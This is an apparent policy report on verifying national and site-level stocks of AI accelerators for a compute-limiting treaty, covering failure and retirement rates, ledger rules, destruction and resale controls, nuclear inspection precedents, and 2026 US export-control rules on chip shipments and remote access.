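The best-known example is Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, described in 2024. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). At that rate, a 72,000-chip site would have about 12,400 interruptions a year. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight accelerators per server, that is about 7,600 a year for 72,000 chips. The paper also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which would mean about 21,000 a year for 72,000 chips,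 so even the interruption rate is uncertain by a factor of almost three.

Few of these interruptions require removing a chip. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% to hardware, but that includes faults in network cables, storage drives and other parts. Faults they classify under the GPU's memory, computing units or temperature account for 214 of the 678 interruptions, or 32%, though some faults they list under other devices also involved GPUs. One faulty server can also stop a job repeatedly. The researchers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to only seven servers.

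Many faults clear without repair. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators in 2025. Ten came with error codes from Nvidia's software, and the prescribed remedy for each was to restart the program, reset the accelerator or reboot the server. Operators also excluded some servers from large jobs for being slow or as a precaution, so exclusion doesn't prove that a server was defective.

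*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. In the data it cites, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The other 77% of ByteDance's failures may not all have led to a chip being removed, since a reset leaves the chip in place.

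According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta tracks the hardware-swap rate of its AMD and Nvidia accelerators separately from training failures and unplanned downtime. An agreement could require operators to report that rate so that inspectors could compare it with the returns in the ledger. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that, over ten months, swaps made up 2.9% of Meta's repairs for one type of network card and 6.7% for another. The rates for accelerators may differ, but these figures show that a count of repairs can far exceed a count of replaced parts.

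Two fleets provide something closer to a removal rate for accelerators. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s for a year. They logged 58 incidents, of which 50 needed only a reset and eight needed a new part. Five of those parts were CPUs, two were network cards, and one was a GPU. The paper reports an annual failure rate of 6.25%, calculated by dividing all eight replacements by the 128 GPUs. The rate for GPUs alone is 0.8%, but because only one was replaced, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 4%. The team had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones.

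The other fleet is Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025) reports that it had 18,688 GPUs installed, but *SSH-Net* (2026) describes records for over 30,000 GPUs across nearly seven years. If each record is a separate device, Titan used at least 11,300 extra GPUs, or about 9% of its installed stock a year. That rate is probably higher than a healthy fleet's. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links Titan's two main types of failure to faulty resistors on the GPU boards, which often led to replacement.

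| Fleet | What the figure counts | Reported | Scaled to 72,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run (2024) | Interruptions | 419 in 54 days | 12,400 |
| Lablup | Failures of all kinds | 17 in 55 days | 16,100 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 7,600 |
| Titan (2012–2019) | Extra GPUs used | Over 11,300 in nearly seven years | About 6,200 |
| Cao and colleagues | GPUs replaced | 1 in 128 in a year | 560 |

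The 640 repairs in the invented ledger are 0.9% of the opening stock, near the bottom of the range for removals. An operator that reported 12,000 removals a year based on the Llama 3 figure would be either confusing the two measures or trying to mislead inspectors.

### The yearly flow at a 72,000-chip site

Sites replace far more chips because of age than because of failure. Cao and colleagues estimate that chips are typically retired around three years after shipment, in line with warranty periods. Google's paper on its training supercomputers uses a lifetime of six years for TPUs. A site that keeps its stock at 72,000 chips would therefore retire 12,000 to 24,000 in an average year and receive as many new ones.

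| Movement | Assumption | Chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Out for repair or replacement | 0.8% to 9% of the stock | 560–6,200 |
| Back from repair, or replaced | Same number | 560–6,200 |
| Retired: sold, transferred or destroyed | Life of three to six years | 12,000–24,000 |
| Delivered in their place | Same number | 12,000–24,000 |
| Total entries | | About 25,000–60,000 |

The flow will be uneven because operators replace the chips in whole halls at a time. The ledger above, with 3,380 movements, would represent a year between upgrades, when few chips move. Staff made 39 mistakes that inspectors could explain, or a little over 1% of movements. At the same error rate, a typical year would produce roughly 290 to 690 mistakes. Reconciling the books monthly would keep each batch small enough to investigate while people still remember what happened.

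The number of chips that leave a site for repair also depends on whether the operator ships only the failed part or the whole machine. If one accelerator fails and the operator sends away the whole NVL72 tray, four chips leave the site. With an eight-chip server, eight leave. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, and every case meant shipping the whole machine, a site with 9,000 eight-chip servers would send out between 17,000 and 43,000 accelerators a year, most of them in working order. An agreement could avoid this by requiring operators to remove the failed board and ship only that, where the design allows it.

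Spares add movements inside the building. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates from errors on Delta, an American supercomputer, that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures, which would be 3,600 to 14,400 accelerators here. When a technician swaps a spare into a rack, the site's total stays the same, but two chips change position and status. Inspectors who ask for either chip will go to the wrong place unless the list is updated.

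### Time limits in transit

Baker's hypothetical treaty limits time in transit, which sets a deadline for matching each shipment to a receipt. If the limit were five days, a missing receipt would be normal until then, but from the sixth day it would be a discrepancy that somebody has to explain.

The danger of a late shipment depends on how many chips it contains as well as how late it is. A single H100 at its rated speed would need about 11,700 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit. The 1,440 accelerators delivered in the ledger would fill 20 NVL72 racks. Each is two and a half times as fast as an H100, so together they could reach the treaty limit in just over three days. Delivery by lorry or ship could easily take longer, so no practical time limit would rule out misuse on the way. But anyone who tried it would have to install the racks, run them and pack them up again,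 which seals on the crates should reveal. Baker also suggests cameras throughout the journey, and GPS devices and security for the vehicles. Inspections at the receiving site can also detect a recent diversion in transit, so it would make sense to sample new arrivals more heavily.

Repairs need a different rule because the chip may be away for a long time. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform with around 2,000 accelerators where repair time depended mainly on an outside servicing firm's schedule. A strict transit limit would produce constant false alarms in that case. The repair workshop should instead be a declared site with its own list, and the transit clock should stop when the board arrives. Inspectors could then visit the workshop and ask to see the boards, as they would at a data center.

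### Minimum stays and the mailbox

Baker's minimum holding period addresses the problem of chips leaving before anyone can check them. Warehouses are a harder case than data centers because they exist to ship things out.

The length of the stay determines how likely inspectors are to arrive during it. If they come at random times, on average r times a year, and a chip has to stay for h days, the chance of at least one visit in that period is:

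P = 1 − e^(−r·h/365)

With twelve visits a year, a chip that stays at a site for 14 days has a 37% chance of being there during a visit, rising to 63% for 30 days and 95% for 91 days. Inspectors check only a sample of the chips on each visit, so the chance that they check that particular chip is much lower. Still, an operator passing the same chips through several sites could no longer count on moving them before inspectors arrived.

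The rule would have little effect on a data center, because it can use the chips during the waiting period. A distributor would lose more, since holding new stock for 91 days would use up about 8% of a three-year working life. Storage sites might therefore need a shorter waiting period and more frequent visits.

A minimum stay requirement depends on a reliable record of when each chip arrived. Without one, an operator could claim that a missing chip had arrived a month ago, stayed the required time and left yesterday. The IAEA's "mailbox" rule prevents this by barring a plant from revising its earlier entries. For chips, the registry itself could be the mailbox, with a time stamp on each arrival and planned departure. Rules could also require the operator to give several days' notice of a shipment, so that inspectors have a chance to see the chips before they leave.

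Failed boards would need an exception to a 30-day wait before shipping. *From ASIC to Fleet* reports that nine in ten repairs to Meta's own network cards took 188 hours (about eight days) or less. If accelerator repairs are similar, the wait would last several times longer than the repair. The operator could instead keep the failed board in a sealed box under a camera for a day or two, which would give inspectors a short time to examine it.

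### Failed parts and witnessed destruction

A dishonest operator could report 500 working accelerators as failed, collect 500 replacements and move the originals to a secret site. The simplest defence is for the maker to send a replacement only after receiving the original, or to charge the full price and notify the registry if the original doesn't arrive by a deadline. The maker should also read each returned chip's identifier and test the chip. Some faults come and go, so an operator may honestly report a working chip as dead, but a high share of working returns would need an explanation.

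Makers already receive many failed chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes a cluster built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that some GPU memory errors clear with a reset, while others need diagnostic tests, after which most of the GPUs go back to the manufacturer. Once the warranty runs out, owners gain nothing from returning a dead chip, so the agreement would have to require them to send it to a registered scrap facility.

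Destruction is the only chip movement that inspectors can't check afterwards. If they doubt a sale or repair, they can visit the buyer or workshop and ask to see the chip, but once a chip has been shredded, they have only the paperwork. Baker therefore proposes "elimination inspections" to catch operators that falsely report melting their chips. Inspectors would watch a specified destruction procedure and leave surveillance equipment running when they aren't there.

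The witness has to check what goes into the shredder as well as watch it run, because an operator could otherwise destroy dummies or long-dead chips under the identifiers of working ones. For the 80 scrapped chips in the ledger, a witness could read every identifier and examine every package. If a site destroyed 24,000 chips, inspectors using the sampling formula would need to check about 300 thoroughly for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 240 dummies. They would have to draw the sample just before destruction, with the whole batch under seal.

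The owner should write a chip off only when the witness signs the destruction certificate. Until then, the chip stays on the list as failed or awaiting destruction, and inspectors can ask to see it. Baker's alternative to witnessed destruction is compulsory storage, which would at least keep the chips countable while they were stored.

### Boards rebuilt from salvaged chips

Scrapped boards can also supply working parts. If a workshop reports 100 GB200 boards as beyond repair, and each has one dead accelerator and one working one, 200 accelerators come off the ledger even though 100 still work. A skilled workshop could combine the working ones into 50 fully working boards, more than enough for a 72-accelerator rack, and none of those accelerators would be on any list.

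Other designs make this easier. Cao and colleagues bought V100s as separate modules, which sit four to a baseboard, and built their servers from these and second-hand boards, processors, memory and network cards. Their cluster shows that a small group can turn retired parts into a working system without buying a complete server.

An honest rebuild would also cause errors in a ledger that tracks only boards, so the job sheet has to list accelerators. Scrapped accelerators should be recorded individually too, so that the workshop has to produce a certificate for each of the 200 chips in the example and can't write off a board with everything on it. If a rebuilt board gets a new number, the old number should stay in the registry with a note of where its accelerators went.

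### Owners who sell or pledge their chips

Resale is hard to control because chip prices fall so far. Cao and colleagues report that the V100, which cost $10,000 at launch in 2018, was selling for about $60 by March 2026. The A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900 in just under six years. An hour of clerical work could cost more than a $60 chip, so owners would have little reason to keep careful records unless the law required it.

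Cheap chips can still matter in large numbers. At their rated speeds, the 128 V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, so they would count as a covered chip cluster under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The whole system would have cost around $22,000 to build in March 2026 and would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if one buyer collected all 72,000 V100s from a retired site, they would equal about 9,100 H100s and could perform the same number of operations in a day and a half.

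A registry could track large lots closely and simplify the paperwork for small ones. But a buyer could then split one large purchase into many small lots under different names. The registry would therefore have to record who ultimately controls each buyer and add up all purchases under the same control, even for buyers it exempts from inspections.

A cloud company may sell its accelerators to an investor and rent them back without moving them. The site's book inventory doesn't change, but the registry must record the new owner, because that owner can later move or resell the chips.

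An owner can also pledge its chips as security for a loan. The chips don't move when the loan is signed, so a ledger of movements would not show it. But if the borrower defaults, the lender may gain the right to seize thousands of accelerators and sell them quickly to the highest bidder. An agreement could require the pledge to be recorded in the registry when the loan is signed, and could allow the lender to release the chips only to a registered buyer at a declared site. Lenders could also help inspectors. A careful lender wants to know that the chips exist and haven't been pledged twice, so it has its own reason to keep a list of identifiers and check it against the racks.

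## How could anyone tell that the first declaration was complete?

Every ledger starts with an opening stock, which the operator supplies. If a company leaves 10,000 accelerators out of its first declaration, its books can still balance every year afterwards, because those chips were never in them. The IAEA checks whether a country's first report is correct, meaning that the listed items exist as described, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Inspectors at a declared data center can check that the declaration is correct, but they can check that it is complete only for the buildings they can enter.

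Makers have already sold many AI chips before any registry existed to record them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had shipped four million Hopper accelerators (the H100's generation) and three million from the next generation, Blackwell, not counting sales to China.

### Working forwards from the factory

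Inspectors could estimate how many chips a country should have and compare that with what its operators declare:

expected stock = chips made + imports − exports − losses − retirements

gap = expected stock − sum of all declarations

For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out. For a single country they matter a great deal, since most countries import all their accelerators. Here is an invented example:

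| Item | Chips | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 1,500,000 | 30,000 (2%) |
| Made at home | 700,000 | 35,000 (5%) |
| Exported | −100,000 | 5,000 (5%) |
| Lost or destroyed in accidents | −10,000 | 5,000 (50%) |
| Retired and scrapped | −150,000 | 30,000 (20%) |
| **Expected stock** | **1,940,000** | **about 55,000** |
| **Declared** | **1,880,000** | |
| **Gap** | **60,000** | |

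Inspectors can count the chips in a rack, but a national total built from estimates has errors that combine as they do in a nuclear plant's material balance for bulk material. An honest country would show a gap of 60,000 chips or more about one time in seven, so this gap is weak evidence of an omission. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors would set their threshold at about 91,000 chips. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting an omission only if it reached about 182,000 chips, or 9% of the stock.

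Identifiers would remove much of this weakness. If the makers handed over the identifier of every chip they had sold, inspectors could cross off each one that appeared in a declaration. They could then ask the first buyer of each remaining chip what happened to it. Some owners would really have scrapped old chips without keeping proof, so the agreement would have to specify how many unproven claims of scrapping to accept.

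### The records and who holds them

No single company or government holds everything this check needs.

| Record | Holder | What it helps establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers processed for each design | Foundries, mainly TSMC in Taiwan | The most chips that could exist | The yield may be uncertain |
| Packaging output | TSMC and specialist packaging firms | How many chips were joined to their memory | Some fail later tests |
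| Memory deliveries | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | A second upper limit | Buyers stockpile memory |
| Sales, warranties and identifiers | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and other designers | Type, number and first buyer | The first buyer is often a server assembler |
| Server shipments | Assemblers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro | Which customer received which chips | Customers can resell |
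| Customs entries | National customs services | Movements between countries | Categories often mix AI servers with other computers, and smugglers lie |
| Purchase and tax records | Owners and tax authorities | What a company bought and wrote off | A company can buy through another firm |

These records are useful together because they count the same chips at different stages. Each model of accelerator needs a fixed number of stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that few companies make. An H100 uses five stacks and a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, uses eight. If memory makers delivered 8.4 million stacks for the B200, the chip maker could have built at most 1.05 million B200s. If it reported one million, inspectors would ask whether the stacks for the other 50,000 were in a warehouse, on rejected chips, or on accelerators that the chip maker had left out.

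The sales records are incomplete without the assemblers' records. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia often delivers first to companies that build servers, so it records a sale before the eventual owner has received anything. Google's TPUs, by contrast, have a short supply chain. Google buys them from the chip designer Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, so three companies have records of the same chips.

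Most of this information is commercially secret, and the companies that hold it are in several countries. An agreement between the United States and China would also need records from companies in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would have to order or allow them to cooperate.

### How well outsiders know the stock today

Epoch AI already attempts the production side of this check in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, without access to company books. For Nvidia, its researchers split the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip models using remarks from its earnings announcements, then divide each model's share by an estimated price per chip. Most of their 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit speed. The draft treaty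 uses a slightly different basis, but the results are usually close.

Companies have occasionally published figures that show how well such estimates do:

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, outside China | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
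| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 (first estimate) | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

The company figures are rounded and Amazon's is a minimum, but they are precise enough to show that a careful outsider's estimate can be off by several hundred thousand chips. Huawei's output is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI collected estimates of its 2025 production that range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

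Simple bookkeeping mistakes can also cause large errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its ownership data because it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". The double count had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Estimates of chip stocks are much more precise when companies disclose their figures. The cloud company CoreWeave has published its year-end chip counts and power capacity, and Epoch AI's 90% range for CoreWeave's stock at the end of 2025 is 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents. An inspecting body that could read the chipmakers' sales records should be able to estimate production more precisely than that. It would still have to find out where the chips went and which ones no longer exist. Epoch AI's database doesn't subtract retired chips.

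Many chips have also been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a lag of about three months between sale and use, so it counts about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 as operating. The other four million would have been in warehouses, in transit or waiting to be installed. A first declaration that covered only running data centers would therefore leave out about a fifth of the computing power, even if every operator was honest.

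### A few per cent of a national stock

A 3% error, respectable for most economic statistics, can be as large as the biggest data centers in the world when the statistic is a count of accelerators. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that over 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which would be about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China probably had a little under 1.9 million, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those estimates imply that China bought legally or made about 1.2 million, and they give a median of 660,000 for the number smuggled in.

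| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20 million | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1 million |
| United States | 14 million | 140,000 | 420,000 | 700,000 |
| China | 1.9 million | 19,000 | 57,000 | 95,000 |

xAI's two Colossus data centers in Memphis, among the largest anywhere, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents between them at that time. That is 4% of the American stock. Smaller amounts would matter too. The 16,384 H100s of Meta's Llama 3 run were fewer than 1% of China's stock, and 19,000 H100s at their rated speed would need about 15 hours to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

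A top-down check could show that a country had left out a large part of its stock, but a total with an error of a few per cent could not rule out a hidden frontier cluster. To rule one out, inspectors would need the chips' identifiers or other evidence that doesn't depend on subtracting one large number from another.

### South Africa's enrichment plant

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem whenever a country with an existing nuclear program accepted full inspections. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its first inventory that October. The list included highly enriched uranium, but the government did not say that it had made the uranium for bombs.

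Inspectors tried to reconstruct the past output of the plant that had enriched the uranium. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, without creating more of it. The amount in the natural uranium that entered the plant therefore has to equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount in the depleted leftovers. The inspectors' totals for the two sides didn't match, which could have meant hidden uranium or poor measurements of the leftovers.

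In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could then question people from the weapons program and trace the uranium from the enrichment plant into the bombs and back into storage. They also examined the plant's old operating records. Later that year, the IAEA concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the uncertainty in such data.

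The inspectors settled the case mainly from the operating records, with help from interviews and visits to any site they asked to see. The IAEA also warned that completeness is inherently hard to verify in a country that has run a large program for many years. It found no sign that anything was missing, which is weaker than proof that the declaration was complete.

### North Korea's 90 grams

In its first report, in May 1992, North Korea declared a much smaller quantity, about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods on one occasion in 1990.

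Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and took samples of its waste. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different composition from the plutonium North Korea had shown the inspectors. American satellite photographs showed two places that appeared to hold undeclared waste.

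In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994, its operators unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how long each rod had been inside. That information might have revealed how much plutonium the reactor had made.

Chemical analysis showed that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false, but nobody outside the country ever established the true amount. Estimates at the time ranged from a few grams more than declared to enough for one or two bombs.

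### Iraq's other buildings

Through the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for the declared reactor fuel there. They had no routine access to the other buildings on the campus, where Iraqi scientists were experimenting with enrichment and had separated a few grams of plutonium. Iraq was also building larger enrichment plants elsewhere.

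The IAEA learned the extent of this only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991, acting on American intelligence, they pursued a convoy of lorries and photographed the enrichment equipment on board while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July. In September, inspectors found documents about weapon design and were surrounded in a car park for four days because they refused to hand them over. The equipment and documents proved what Iraq had hidden, which accounting for its declared uranium would not have exposed.

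Baker reports that Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen the inspection system considerably. Under newer agreements called Additional Protocols, countries must also declare certain non-nuclear buildings, such as those next to nuclear plants, and let inspectors visit them. Countries must also report small amounts of material that were previously exempt. A chip agreement could copy both rules, applying the first to buildings beside declared data centers and the second to owners of small numbers of chips.

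### What carries over to chips

Reconstruction, the method inspectors used in South Africa, should work better for recent chips than it did for uranium. Inspectors there depended on one government's records, while chip inspectors could compare records from foundries, memory makers, designers and assemblers. To keep 100,000 accelerators out of the production records, a government would have to get several companies, often in different countries, to falsify matching records for past years. Much of the paperwork should also still exist because, as Epoch AI points out, chips sold in the last two years would make up a large majority of the world's computing power even if no chip ever wore out. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025.

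The remaining 29% is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown, including dozens of smaller cloud companies. Each resale makes a chip harder to trace from its maker's records, and a bankrupt buyer can't answer questions about where its chips went.

Smuggling weakens the check further. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. On the median estimate, China could declare every chip it had legally imported or made, match the official records exactly, and still leave out a third of its stock.

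A worldwide check could still show that a smuggled chip had disappeared, even if it couldn't show where the chip had gone. If a maker had sold the chip to a company in Malaysia, for example, inspectors who checked the makers' list against the chips there would find it missing. But this works only if the country of first sale is part of the agreement.

Chips from a secret or uncooperative maker leave no such gap, because they were never on a list that inspectors could see. Domestic production outside the main makers' records is therefore the hardest part of the problem. If the maker numbers its chips in sequence, inspectors could use a method that Allied statisticians applied to captured German tanks in the Second World War:

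estimated total = highest number seen × (1 + 1/sample size) − 1

Suppose inspectors read 500 randomly chosen serial numbers from one chip model, and the highest is 399,000. They would estimate that the maker had produced about 399,800 of them. If the maker had reported 300,000, it would have to explain the difference. But a maker that expected this check could scramble its serial numbers or give its secret production a separate series.

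Chips have no real equivalent of the americium that exposed North Korea, so people may be a better source of evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing staff and setting up programs to protect and reward whistleblowers, and note that neither needs new technology. Many people would have to know about a hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators, including those who install it, supply its power and use it. It is unclear how many would talk, especially in a country that punishes informants' families.

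North Korea's unloaded reactor also suggests that evidence should be protected before an agreement starts. In the months beforehand, owners could scrap old servers and delete purchase records, then claim that any missing chips had been retired. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring companies, as soon as negotiations begin, to preserve their records and to destroy hardware only in front of witnesses.

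### As the older chips age

Once a registry records new chips at the factory, only the chips made before it opened remain uncertain, and their share of the total stock could fall quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, chips from before the registry would make up 16% of it after two years, even if none had been retired. If sales stopped growing when the registry opened, the share after two years would be about 45%.

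Hidden chips becoming a smaller share of a country's stock does little to enforce a fixed limit on training, because old chips can still reach that limit. Suppose a country with two million H100-equivalents has hidden 100,000 H100s, and 9% of those fail each year, the top of the range for removals at known fleets. After three years, about 75,000 would still work. If the country's total stock had grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, the hidden chips' share of it would have fallen from 5% to about 0.24%. But the time they need to perform 10²⁴ operations at their rated speed would have risen only from 2.8 hours to 3.7.

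If the owner of a secret cluster can't replace its chips without being noticed, it also has less reason than other companies to retire them after three to six years. It could keep them running with salvaged parts.

Inspectors could make this harder by blocking ordinary repair and resale. Makers could refuse to service any accelerator whose identifier wasn't in the registry, and buyers could refuse to take one. An owner that had forgotten a few hundred old chips would then have a reason to declare them late, especially if the agreement allowed corrections without penalty during the first year. A government that had hidden its chips would probably ignore the offer and do its own repairs.

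## What have real checks on AI chip stocks found?

No treaty inspector has ever counted AI chips. The practical evidence comes from export-control checks, which the US government and the companies that sell the hardware run to find out whether chips sold to one buyer have ended up with another. These checks have led to criminal charges and traced at least one rack to China, but they don't show much about how many chips are missing. Nvidia says it counted every chip at one customer, which is still under criminal investigation.

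Export officials also have a narrower job than treaty inspectors would. They look for chips that have gone to China or another restricted destination. They don't count the chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, and they have no right to search Chinese data centers for smuggled chips.

### Approved data centers abroad

In October 2024, the US government created something close to a declared data center. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, let data centers in certain countries apply for approval as trusted users. Suppliers could then send advanced chips to approved data centers without a license for each shipment.

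Before approving a site, the government reviewed its physical security and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway To Export Advanced*. Once approved, the operator had to file reports and accept on-site reviews, and it could move the chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. This is a small version of the closed system that Baker proposes for a treaty.

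In January 2025, the bureau split the program in two as part of its "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing scheme. One reason was that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, protect the software and use the computing power (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). A chip registry would also have to settle who is responsible for a chip.

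The new version also required a company with worldwide approval to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with 200,000 controlled chips could therefore put up to 14,000 in one such country. If it put 15,000 there, it could appear to comply by claiming a worldwide total of 214,300. Officials would have to verify the company's stock everywhere to enforce the limit in one country, so a fixed number of chips per country would be easier to inspect.

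The same rule let any recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, with less scrutiny. Ten front companies could together have received about 17,000 H100s a year unless officials discovered that they had the same owner.

The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule and ended the data center approvals. The program is therefore more useful as a set of terms to copy than as a source of findings.

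### What exporters must report each month

The rule that replaced it, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month under a new section, 15 CFR 743.10.

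National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required fields. The table adds what each field would contribute to an account of chips.

| Field in the monthly report | How an inspector could use it |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | Finding who answers for the chips |
| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Assigning the chips to a country and a holder |
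| Export classification, product name and SKU | Identifying the model |
| TPP | Adding up different models |
| Quantity | Updating the book inventory |
| Transaction date | Matching the shipment to a receipt |

The list has no serial numbers, and a SKU, the seller's code for a product, is the same for every unit of a model. If an exporter reported deliveries of 720 and then 1,440 accelerators to a company in Malaysia, officials would know to expect 2,160, but they couldn't tell from the reports whether the company had swapped some of them for others.

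Officials also need to check whether a reported quantity counts chips or servers, because the controls cover both. The controls still apply after a foreign manufacturer builds a US-controlled chip into its own product. A report of 90 eight-chip servers means 720 accelerators, and officials need the product code to make the conversion.

The reports are also incomplete, because they record deliveries but not failures or scrapping. If the maker replaced 500 failed accelerators and the exporter reported the replacements as new shipments, the expected stock would rise by 500 while the real stock stayed the same. Officials would need the operator's records of returns and disposals before they could treat a shortfall as suspicious.

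Exporters must report a shipment by the first business day of the following month, so a shipment on 1 December 2026 need not be reported until 4 January 2027, 34 days later. In that time, about 340 H100s running at their rated speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit. The reports are therefore better suited to recording where chips went than to stopping a diversion. The first reports were due on 1 December 2026, so it is too early to judge their accuracy.

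### The limit of 12 million TPP

The 2026 rule also covers chips that never leave their data center. Chinese companies that can't buy the most advanced American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a group of restricted countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

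The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. The exact figure is 758 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824). At their rated speed, that many H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 15 days. Four NVL72 racks total just under 12 million TPP, and a fifth would exceed it.

This is a limit on what a customer can use, so counting chips can't enforce it. A data center with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the limit. An inspector could verify all 100,000 identifiers and still not know who was using the chips. The relevant record is the operator's list of customers and the computing power each can use.

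Under the rule, exporters must get enough detail about a data center's customer checks to know whether restricted companies own or control any of its customers, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. If the data center can't or won't provide that detail, the government will presume that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. This gives data centers a strong reason to hand over a customer list, but the exporter may have little way to check that the list is true.

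An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among its own connected sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the total covers linked data centers, including those that share resources or balance workloads over a network. But a company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers could stay under the limit at each one while having 7,000 in total. It would need to use no more than half of each data center's computing capacity, because the government says its older rules already require a license when a restricted company uses more than that.

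TPP is also an awkward unit for rented computing, because it measures how fast hardware is, not how long a customer rents it. A customer that uses 1,500 H100s for twelve hours a day gets as much work from them as one that uses 750 all day, but has access to twice the TPP.

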